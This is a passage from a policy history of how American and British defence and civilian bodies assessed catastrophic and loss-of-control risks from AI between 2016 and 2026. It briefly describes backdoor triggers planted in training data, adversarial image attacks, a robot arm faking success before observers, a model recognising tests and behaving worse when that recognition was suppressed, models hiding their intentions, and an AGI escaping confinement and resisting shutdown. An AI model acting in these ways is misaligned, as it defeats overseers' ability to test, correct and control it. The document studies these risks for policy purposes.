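JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) was blunter about AGI than the White House. The panel wrote that to most computer scientists, the supposed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". It saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI for particular tasks, and it advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest". The Federation of American Scientists, summarizing the report in its own words, placed sentient machines "far over the horizon". JASON made the narrower argument that the fears came from predictions about one small and slow-moving area of research.

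The panel was much more worried about neural networks, and it explained why with a picture of a panda. A network identified the animal correctly with 57.7% confidence. Researchers then worked out which changes to the picture would push the network fastest toward a different answer, and made those changes too faint for a person to see. The network then identified the panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

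JASON did not expect more testing to remove such errors. A color picture a thousand pixels wide and a thousand high consists of three million numbers, which have far too many possible combinations to test. Engineers also cannot predict every response by inspecting the network, because its behavior depends on millions of values set in training. Two networks trained for the same job on the same pictures in a different order will have different values and will probably disagree in rare cases. The panel concluded that nobody could know how a network would respond to every input. It called this a "potential roadblock" to military use, particularly in lethal systems.

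The panel suggested using a network as one component of a larger system in which conventional software would supervise the network. It also wanted the Pentagon to help turn AI from a craft into a branch of engineering, and to test systems well outside their intended operating conditions. Asked about the open letter, the panel replied that methods for verifying AI were "immature".

JASON wrongly expected the breakthroughs in neural networks to affect AGI "only modestly", but they became the basis of the general-purpose models that now cause concern. The White House council had made much the same mistake three months earlier, so the error does not distinguish military advisers from civilian ones. JASON's warning about validation has held up better, since in 2025 some companies still could not rule out dangerous abilities through testing.

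The narrow view of the subject also lasted. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), which does research mainly for the Pentagon, defined the scope of an AI study as "Narrow AI not General AI".

### Research at DARPA and IARPA

Intelligence officials raised concerns about AI security before the White House or JASON published their reports. In his annual threat assessment to Congress in February 2016, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, warned that AI systems could be deceived in ways that might be hard to anticipate. He also warned that their spread could lead to accidents, cyberattacks and better foreign weapons, but he did not discuss superintelligence.

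Defense and intelligence research agencies then funded several programs on the weaknesses the advisers had described. DARPA's Explainable AI program, announced in August 2016, paid researchers to build systems that could explain their answers to users. Assured Autonomy, which followed in 2017, addressed the Defense Science Board's question about machines that learn. Its researchers tried to prove some properties of a vehicle's software during design, then add monitors that would keep checking during operation whether the proof still applied.

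In 2019 DARPA started a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which dealt with attacks such as altering a picture of a panda so that a neural network misidentifies it. Researchers had been patching networks against one attack at a time, and attackers would then find another. DARPA wanted a theory of what makes a network vulnerable and defenses that would work against whole classes of attack.

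IARPA's TrojAI program, from the same year, dealt with sabotage during training. An attacker could, for example, add pictures to the training data in which every stop sign with a yellow sticker is labeled "speed limit". The finished network would read ordinary stop signs correctly and pass its tests, but mistake a stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit sign. IARPA asked teams to build software that could inspect a finished network and estimate whether it contained a hidden trigger, without any information about what the trigger was. NIST, a civilian agency, tested and scored the entries.

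All these programs meet the funding test for failures of military systems, and they are the strongest evidence that the defense side acted early between 2016 and 2020. They are less closely related to loss of control. A saboteur's trigger and a goal that a model picked up by accident could both produce a system that behaves well during testing and badly afterward, so a tool that detects one might help detect the other. But TrojAI dealt with human attackers, and DARPA's programs usually dealt with vehicles or image classifiers doing military jobs. The agencies were also funding the development of much more capable AI. In 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on the field, and security and reliability were only part of the plan.

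### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense policy law for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, was also a member. The commission was independent of the Pentagon, but its subject and several of its members came from the defense world, so it doesn't fit well as either a defense or a civilian body.

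In their final report of March 2021, the members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence focused mainly on competition with China. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They gave AGI little attention in the roughly 750-page report and proposed nothing for it on the scale of their plans for AI that agencies could soon buy.

They did treat two other dangers, misuse and escalation, more directly than earlier official reports had. They warned that AI could help someone make a pathogen more lethal. They also worried that AI-enabled weapons from different countries might interact in unexpected ways and widen a conflict before leaders could react. They advised the president to affirm publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They opposed a global ban on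 autonomous weapons because they did not think other countries would obey it or anyone could verify it.

The next year, the Pentagon adopted a version of the nuclear rule in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Of the rules American officials wrote about AI in these years, this one covers the largest possible catastrophe. It applies only to American systems, and outsiders cannot check whether the United States follows it.

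### The catastrophe law and the NIST framework

Two months later Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required Homeland Security to assess such risks. The law covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies. AI comes under the last of these. Officials must also plan for the survival of the population, but the act places no duty on AI developers.

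The Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, was legally required to assess global catastrophic risks, and its first assessment included AI as one of six hazards. The department relied on RAND, which runs a research center for it, to do the analysis.

NIST, which sets technical standards for industry, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for it in another defense policy law, for fiscal year 2021. Most of the framework is general advice on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of an organization's AI. But NIST advised that when "catastrophic risks are present", developers should safely stop work until they can manage the risk. It also advised organizations to have a way to switch off systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use.

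Taken literally, the advice to stop is stricter than anything in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and it applies to any kind of AI. But the framework is voluntary, and the developer decides whether a risk is catastrophic.

### Commerce and the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, contained the first binding American rule aimed at the most capable commercial models. Its definition of "dual-use foundation models" covered models that could make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks. It also covered models that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, a loss-of-control risk that the White House had set aside seven years earlier.

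The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training or planning to train such a model, how they were protecting it from theft, and what their red teams had found. Until Commerce set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any public model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

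The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The White House gave this defense power to a civilian department, Commerce, probably in part because Commerce already dealt with technology companies and had staff who surveyed industry under the same act.

Other departments got research tasks. The Energy Department had to develop tests of whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and Homeland Security had to study how AI might help someone make such weapons. The Pentagon's tasks included trying out AI to find flaws in military software and commissioning the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity.

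By the four tests, the order named misuse and loss of control, started research on them and imposed a rule, but it did not allow Commerce to refuse or change a model. If a company reported that its model could deceive its overseers, officials had no power under the order to delay the model's release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the regulation that would have made such reports routine.

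### The US AI Safety Institute

Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST that was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. He had mainly studied how to keep control of machines that are more capable than the people supervising them, so the institute had expertise in loss of control from its first months.

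The institute signed its access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That November it published the results of a joint test that it and its British counterpart had run on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release. The institutes measured how well the model could help with biology and hacking, write software, and develop AI, and how easily people could get around its safeguards. The test of AI development is relevant to the intelligence explosion that the White House described in 2016.

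This research studied the actual systems that people were worried about, while DARPA and IARPA had mostly studied smaller networks to understand a type of weakness. But the companies took part voluntarily and decided what to do about the results.

The National Science Foundation, another civilian agency, funds university research and supported more basic work. In 2023 it began a $20 million program on the safety of machine learning systems. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports many groups concerned about AI catastrophe, helped fund the program. The first grants totaled $10.9 million and covered safety broadly, including the safety of robots and vehicles, so only some of the money went toward studying anything like loss of control.

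### The State Department's report on extinction

A small State Department contract produced the strongest language in any document an American agency paid for in this period. In late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, the department's nonproliferation bureau hired the company Gladstone AI for $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. The company's founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, wrote the report with Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. They spoke to more than 200 people in government and industry.

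The report, which became public in March 2024, warned that advanced AI could in the worst case "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". It described two routes to catastrophe: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. It proposed legal limits on the computing power that companies could use to train a model, a new agency to license the largest projects, and possible criminal penalties for publishing the inner workings of powerful models.

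The report carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the views of the department or the government, and the administration did not adopt its main proposals. It is therefore poor evidence of what American diplomats believed. Its funding is stronger evidence, because officials in the bureau chose to pay for a study of loss of control about a year before the executive order. These officials were civilians who normally dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

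### The 2024 national security memorandum

Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, divided the testing of advanced models among several agencies. The AI Safety Institute became the companies' main point of contact with the government, and had 180 days to try to test at least two models before their release. It was to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the creation of other models that could do these things. The NSA was to run classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to run classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

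So even in a directive on national security, the White House gave a standards agency the lead and had a defense agency support it with classified knowledge. The following month the institute set up and chaired a joint task force on such testing, with members from the Pentagon and the Energy Department's laboratories.

The memorandum set stricter rules for the government's own AI systems than for commercial models, for which testing remained voluntary. A framework issued with it barred defense and intelligence agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. This turned the Pentagon's 2022 statement into a presidential prohibition.

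### Who was first on each danger

The table gives the earliest clear public entry for each danger and each test, including the older military work on weapons.

| Danger | Named it officially | Paid for research | Made a binding rule | Could refuse or change a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a military system | Pentagon, by 2012 | Pentagon, by 2006 | Pentagon, 2012 | Pentagon, 2012 |
| Escalation through AI | National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | No clear first | Pentagon, 2022 (nuclear weapons only) | Nobody |
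| Misuse of AI for mass harm | National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce, from 2023 | Commerce, 2023 (reporting only) | Nobody |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | White House science office, 2016 | State Department, 2022 | Commerce, 2023 (reporting only) | Nobody |

Some of these entries are debatable. Clapper's 2016 warning that AI would help foreign weapons programs could count as identifying the risk of misuse, which would give the intelligence agencies a five-year lead. The State Department's contract paid for a policy study, so if only technical research counts, the National Science Foundation was the first to study loss of control, in 2023. Classified work could change any of the dates, more likely by showing that the defense side started earlier.

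The Pentagon was not ahead of civilian agencies on loss of control, however, unless it did a great deal of work in secret. Its research office asked scientists about the subject in 2016, and they advised it not to worry. Civilian agencies received much the same advice that year. The civilian agencies returned to the question in 2022 and 2023, when models had become far more capable, but at the end of 2024 they still had no legal power to stop one.

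## What did security think tanks and war colleges contribute?

In February 2016, a few months before the White House workshops on AI, a former Pentagon official published a detailed study of how humans could lose control of autonomous weapons. Analysts at security think tanks later wrote about nuclear escalation and, after ChatGPT appeared, about AGI. They often explained the dangers more fully than the agencies did. It is much harder to establish what the armed forces did with their advice.

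RAND does a large share of its work for the Pentagon, so it belongs to the defense establishment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published several of the best-known works. It employs many former officials and writes for a defense audience, but it does not work mainly for the Pentagon. Counting CNAS as part of the establishment makes the defense record look stronger.

### Scharre and the theory of normal accidents

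Paul Scharre led the drafting of Directive 3000.09 before he moved to CNAS. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) compared weapons that choose their own targets with weapons that wait for a person to approve each target. He left law and ethics aside and assumed that the weapon would work properly most of the time.

In Scharre's account, operators control a machine if they can predict what it will do and correct it when it does something else. Loss of control therefore includes any behavior the operator did not intend, which covers far more than an AI resisting being switched off. Scharre discussed AGI in a footnote, noting that it might bring more serious problems and referring readers to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

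The damage from a failure depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the machine keeps going before somebody can stop it. A weapon that needs approval for each target pauses after every engagement, but one that doesn't could keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If a whole fleet shared the same flaw, every weapon in it could fail at once. Soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

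Scharre thought better testing would make such failures rarer but could not rule them out. He relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which applies to systems that are both complex, so their parts can interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so a fault in one part spreads to others before people can respond. A serious accident in such a system may be unlikely in any given year, but it is inevitable over a long enough time. Designers can't calculate the odds because they can't list all the combinations of faults.

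Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve left closed blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. The reactor shut itself down, but the core stayed hot and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

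All of this took 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one that had stuck open. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong, though reasonable given what their instruments showed. Any one of the faults would have been easy to prevent, but nobody had predicted the combination.

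Scharre used the 2011 Fukushima disaster to show how a single event can defeat several safeguards that look independent. The plant had protection against earthquakes, power cuts and floods. The earthquake cut the power and also caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which came over the 30-foot wall and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. Identical copies of a weapon's software have a similar weakness, because if one copy mishandles a situation, the rest probably will too, and in war an enemy will be looking for that situation.

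He also cited a military example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. The Patriot's software misclassified the plane as a missile. The system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves also failed, as it had in many training exercises. A human operator still had to approve the shot, but trusted the software and approved it.

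Scharre proposed keeping a person in the loop as a fail-safe and combining human judgment with machine speed. The Patriot case is a problem for this remedy because a person was in the loop and did not catch the error. Scharre's better argument is that requiring a person to approve every shot limits how many wrong targets a faulty weapon can hit before someone notices.

High-reliability theorists are more optimistic than Perrow. They argue that some organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents because they train constantly, build in backups and report small errors. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares the two theories and draws attention to an earlier stage, when militaries buy and develop the software. Perrow's normal accident theory is hard to disprove, because a system with a clean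 record may not have failed yet. The theory gives commanders a good reason to expect failures, but they can't determine from it whether a particular weapon is too dangerous to use.

### Danzig's case against relying on superiority

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) at Harvard for IARPA. They expected AI to matter as much to national security as nuclear weapons or aircraft had, and they looked for lessons in how the government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. They wanted the United States to keep its lead, support peaceful uses and reduce catastrophic risk. Among other things, they recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set up organizations dedicated to AI safety.

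Allen and Chan treated leadership and safety as goals the government could pursue together. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that pursuing leadership makes safety harder to achieve. The report also covers synthetic biology.

The United States seeks military superiority mainly because an enemy who expects to lose a war may decide not to start one. Danzig accepted that reason, but he pointed out that deterrence works only on people's intentions, so it cannot prevent software from malfunctioning.

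Danzig expected such failures to be common because the new technologies are complex, opaque, unfamiliar and interconnected. Some would be accidents. Others would be emergent effects, in which systems that each work as designed together produce a result nobody intended. Enemies would also sabotage some systems. He concluded that on a number of occasions the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

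He then argues that when one military invents something, others soon copy it, and many of them will have lower safety standards and less money to meet them. Each new owner also adds more systems that can interact in unexpected ways. A pathogen or computer virus that another country releases by mistake can reach the United States. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at the one Iranian plant its makers had targeted, also spread to computers in other countries. So when the United States advances the technology, it increases a danger that its lead can't protect it from.

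Danzig did not think anyone could estimate this risk reliably, and he saw no way to eliminate it or even stop it from growing. He also disagreed with Scharre about keeping people in the loop, which he thought had a small and shrinking benefit. The Patriot case supports him, because an operator who relies on the machine for information and has only seconds to respond will struggle to correct its errors.

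His first proposal was to assume that failures will happen and prepare for them. The military puts immense effort into planning for hostile acts, and he wanted it to shift some of it to planning for mistakes. He also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to choose designs that limit the damage from a failure and make recovery easier. They would have to do this early, since computer networks had proved expensive to secure after everyone came to depend on them.

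The proposal he considered hardest was to help rivals keep control of their own systems. He suggested shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms, treaties and agreed procedures for reporting accidents. The work of an adversary's safety engineers would then benefit the United States.

Danzig did not ask the military to give up its lead, and his argument does not show how much of that lead would be worth trading for safety. If the risk of accidents can't be estimated, nobody can show that it outweighs the attacks that superiority prevents. But his argument does mean that a lead over China or Russia can't be treated as a safety policy. He wrote mainly about how military technologies fail and interact, and "loss of control" in the report's subtitle covers much more than an AI that defies its makers.

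### RAND on AI and nuclear war

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 with nuclear specialists and AI researchers. Geist and Lohn studied the danger of escalation, and their most important example did not involve a malfunction.

Nuclear powers deter one another because each can hit back after an attack. They put some of their missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy can't find and destroy them all. AI that sifted through satellite images and other sensor data might find these missiles. A government that feared a rival's AI could do this might spread out its missiles, give local commanders permission to fire or, in a crisis, strike first, even if the AI didn't actually work. Geist and Lohn thought a system that nearly worked could be more dangerous than one that did.

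Security analysts saw an early sign of AI's role in nuclear strategy in Russia's plan for a nuclear-armed undersea drone that would steer itself across the ocean to the American coast. Russian leaders worried that American missile defenses and precision weapons would leave them unable to retaliate, and they hoped AI would help solve the problem.

The experts disagreed about whether AI could track the missiles. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included an expert on generating realistic fake images, thought the side being tracked could always fool the software, much as researchers had made a neural network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Some AI researchers also suggested that governments might control military AI through its hardware, because only a few factories made the necessary chips, but many of the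 other participants doubted this.

Geist and Lohn left superintelligence out of their study of nuclear strategy because they expected it to "either save or destroy humanity" and make the world unrecognizable. That limit was sensible, since such a world would leave little nuclear strategy to analyze, but it meant that one of the most detailed defense-side works on catastrophe deliberately excluded the largest catastrophe.

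### How AGI moved out of the footnotes

After ChatGPT appeared, analysts at CNAS and RAND began to treat advanced AI as a subject in its own right. In *Catalyzing Crisis*, published by CNAS in June 2024, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers argued that officials were overlooking plausible catastrophes because the public debate had split between present harms, such as bias, and human extinction. The report covers the misuse of AI for biological weapons, accidental exchanges between automated weapons, and financial crashes. It lists loss of control as one of many technical problems, along with the tight coupling that Perrow had described.

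Drexel and Withers judged that AI had not yet significantly changed any catastrophic risk, "at least not in any obvious ways". They thought an AI catastrophe was especially likely to start in China, because its government was pushing AI hard, had handled past crises badly and censored news of accidents. Censorship is a good reason to think the world would hear about a Chinese accident too late, but a weaker reason to expect the accident to happen there first, since American companies were building the most capable models.

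RAND went further in the testimony that Mitre gave senators in March 2025, which sorted the security problems of AGI into five:

- a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not hit back
- a shift in world power toward the countries that make the best use of AGI
- a "malicious mentor" that teaches people without expertise to build dangerous weapons
- an AGI that breaks out of its confinement, acts on its own across computer networks and resists being switched off
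- a race so tense that it starts the war it was meant to prevent

Here loss of control has the same standing as war and terrorism. Two of the other problems, wonder weapons and shifts in power, are mainly about which country comes out ahead. In a talk that June, Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that hurried to build a wonder weapon before its rival would make the race more dangerous.

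RAND ran exercises called "Day After AGI", in which someone plays the national security adviser and participants advise on a sudden crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which the advice depended on whether players were more afraid of China or of threats to humanity as a whole. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) borrows an idea from nuclear planning, that a country able to survive a first strike has less reason to fire early. It argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough that the country would not need to win an all-out race.

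Not everyone in these circles thinks racing is the main danger. RAND's AGI initiative, which has philanthropic funders, commissioned papers with Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center. In one of them, in the center's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argued that faster development of AGI could make relations between the major powers more stable.

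CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) is the closest study of how a military AI might come to pursue the wrong goal. It distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Making a targeting system more capable will reduce the mistakes caused by its limited ability, but if it has learned to seek the wrong targets, it will find more of them. Tests may not reveal misalignment. In one experiment, people watching through a camera trained a robotic arm to grasp an object, but the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

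Newer models are also harder to test because they can often tell that they are being tested. On some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it suspected a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved more. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would behave in a real operation.

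Military work could make alignment harder still. Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need to keep secrets, deceive and use force. Engineers would have to produce a model that deceives an enemy when authorized but never its own commander. CNAS also warned government buyers against simply rejecting models whose written reasoning shows bad intentions, because developers might respond by training the models to hide those intentions.

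CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and its framework explains how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as a result. Scharre had left the subject to a footnote ten years earlier. But the report focuses on national advantage, so an official could use its framework without deciding whether anyone would be able to control AGI.

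### What the war colleges published

The war colleges and other military universities educate officers and run their own journals and presses. Faculty, students and outsiders express their own views in these publications, so an article is not a statement of military policy.

Some of this work dealt with escalation. Zachary Davis of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote about AI, deterrence and surprise attack in the National Defense University's journal *PRISM* in 2019. In 2020 James Johnson argued in Air University's *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that AI could help conventional weapons threaten a country's nuclear forces, a danger close to the one RAND had described. Both articles appeared after the RAND report, and neither author was a serving officer.

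Other authors with military teaching posts wanted to give machines more authority. In August 2019, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology, argued that faster missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond. It proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response decided in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, publicly rejected the idea the following month. He strongly favored military AI but named nuclear command as the one area where he would pause.

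Shanahan later wrote a chapter on AI and perception in a crisis for *Human Machine War*, a book from Air University Press. Another chapter in the book presents faster decisions as a decisive advantage in war.

Marine Corps University published more direct speculation about superintelligence. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, in its journal, predicts that AI will advance toward general intelligence over the coming decades and describes the strategic and even existential concerns this would raise. It also discusses what war would mean once machines had far surpassed the people who fight it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Ben Zweibelson, imagines the US government using emergency powers to take control of OpenAI and similar AGI systems, followed by several years of astonishing progress and a new cold war over AI.

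There is no public sign that either essay changed doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight. Sometimes the Pentagon influenced the essayists instead. An essay on high-stakes decisions in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, and presents a human "in the loop" for lethal decisions as current Pentagon policy, but Directive 3000.09 does not require one. If a writer in a war college journal could misread the rule, some officers in the field probably misunderstood it too.

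### What civilian institutes were publishing

Civilian researchers were studying superintelligence at least as early as security think tanks and war colleges. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. By then, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had been studying extreme risks for almost a decade, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been working on the control of advanced AI for even longer.

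They were also early to address military accidents. In October 2014 John Borrie of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gave a talk on catastrophic accidents in complex systems and what they meant for weapons control. Scharre cited the talk sixteen months later and thanked Borrie for comments on his draft. In April 2016 Scharre took part in an expert meeting that UNIDIR held for its *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*. The argument about normal accidents therefore developed among people who were exchanging ideas, and it is not clear that the Pentagon's former staff started it.

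The same people also worked with AI researchers on misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, had 26 authors from universities, companies and nonprofits, including Scharre, Allen and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. In 2021, *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addressed unintended disasters. It warned that governments, businesses and militaries were preparing to put fragile AI into critical systems.

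More recent civilian work often uses the methods of security analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies a standard formula that risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. A threat is normally a person or country that intends harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness they can exploit. Loss of control fits this formula badly, because a weakness in human oversight could turn the AI itself into the threat. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a Canadian policy institute, lists a rogue superintelligence as an existential threat, alongside war between AI powers and tyranny by whoever controls the technology.

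The security think tanks added a detailed account of how the danger would work inside a military, with examples ranging from the Patriot operator's console to the hunt for missile launchers. A defense official could do more with that than with a general warning about superintelligence.

### Whether the military was listening

Some officials did hear these arguments. Staff from the Army and the office of the secretary of defense attended RAND's third workshop on nuclear war in 2017, along with diplomats from the State Department's arms control bureau. When CNAS launched Danzig's report in June 2018, the speakers included General James Cartwright, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Jeff Alstott, a program manager at IARPA. The next year Alstott started TrojAI, the IARPA program on sabotaged neural networks. Danzig's report had warned of sabotage, among other dangers, but the agency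 may well have come to the subject on its own.

However, a day at a workshop requires little commitment from an institution, and most of the authors did not speak for one. The MacArthur Foundation, not the Pentagon, paid for Scharre's study, and Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* presented it as a warning from a former official. Former officials may be saying what their old colleagues privately believe, or they may have left because few colleagues agreed with them. Surveys are better evidence of what the profession thinks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), for example, surveyed more than 100 practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

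In 2017, Allen and Chan asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for dedicated AI safety organizations, but the US AI Safety Institute opened six years later in the Commerce Department. Danzig did not think his own advice had sunk in either. He told ChinaTalk in July 2025 that the Pentagon already knew that AI mattered and now had to "get out of bed".

By then defense officials knew the vocabulary of AI risk. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, mentions alignment only to conclude that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

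## Did the same order hold in Britain, the European Union and China?

Britain and China have large defense establishments, while the European Union has almost none of its own. If military culture leads officials to take AI catastrophes seriously early, defense bodies should have engaged first in Britain and China, and attention should have come late in the European Union.

The public record on loss of control goes against both predictions. Civilian bodies raised the issue first in Britain and, as far as outsiders can tell, in China. The EU has passed a stricter law on it than either country. Military writers have a better record on the failure of weapons.

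### Britain's military forecasters

The Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) forecasts how the world might change over about thirty years. Its forecasting program began in 2001 and has informed the national security strategy, according to the Ministry of Defence (2014). DCDC was probably the part of the British government most likely to think early about AI that people could not control.

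DCDC's *Global Strategic Trends 2007-2036* said that scientists might replicate "genuine intelligence" before 2035. This was a bold prediction for 2007, but the report's paragraph on the risks of AI was about criminals and terrorists exploiting society's reliance on it. The report also predicted that AI and robotics would allow the use of lethal force without human intervention, which it treated as a legal and ethical issue. Elsewhere it warned that technological breakthroughs could have unintended and "potentially catastrophic effects", but it did not apply this warning to machine intelligence in particular. RAND's forecasting panels had made a similar omission in 1964.

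DCDC, the Ministry of Defence's forecasting centre, wrote a chapter on "strategic shocks", such as a giant volcanic eruption, because it thought trends alone could not describe the future. The fifth edition of *Global Strategic Trends* (2014) describes a shock in which climate change causes repeated harvest failures and sudden mass migration. But in its chapter on automation, the main social danger is mass unemployment leading to unrest.

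In that chapter, the forecasters also thought some countries might replace large numbers of soldiers with robots by 2045. They expected Western armed forces to leave military decisions to humans for ethical reasons, but warned that others might be more willing to give up accountability for speed. They also thought callers would probably be unable to tell a virtual telephone operator from a human one by 2045, and companies came close to that within about a decade of the forecast.

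Later editions of the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* gave AI more space. The sixth edition includes automation and "managing technological change" among its sixteen topics. The 2024 edition lists society's growing dependence on AI as one of its main trends, alongside migration, pollution and food shortages. However, the ministry states in a summary of that edition that the findings do not represent official policy. The forecasts are therefore evidence of DCDC's views but only weak evidence of the ministry's.

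DCDC's most alarming passage about machines appeared in a 2011 doctrine note on drones, which asked whether technology had already put everyone on an "incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality". The note called for a debate on the ethics of unmanned weapons before they became common.

But the same note defined autonomous weapons very narrowly, as machines that could understand what their commander was trying to achieve and choose their own way of doing it. The Pentagon's directive of the following year used a much broader definition, so Britain could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still build ones that the Pentagon would put through senior review. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the British definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

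### What members of Parliament heard in 2016

On October 12, 2016, the day the White House published its report on AI, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The committee had decided to investigate after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy.

The legislators knew of the argument about superintelligence and quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists joint evidence from four organizations concerned with existential risk, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The committee also described work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" meant to let people interrupt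 an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety needed serious attention. Safety could include loss of control, but extinction was not on the list. The committee thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules and recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Among other tasks, the commission would advise on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. The existential-risk groups had proposed something similar, modeled on the philosopher Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF.

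The position in the British report was much the same as the White House's, but legislators wrote the report, so it does not show that any ministry was engaged.

Britain had a strong defense ministry, but that was evidently not enough to produce a rule on weapons as early as the Pentagon's. In November 2015 the government told a United Nations meeting that it was not convinced of the value of new guidelines or laws on autonomous weapons, because it considered the existing law of war sufficient. It also promised that British weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, asked officials to explain what form that control would take. The Pentagon's directive was by then three years old, but the Ministry of Defence did not issue a comparable one on AI, JSP 936, until November 2024.

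### How AGI entered British policy

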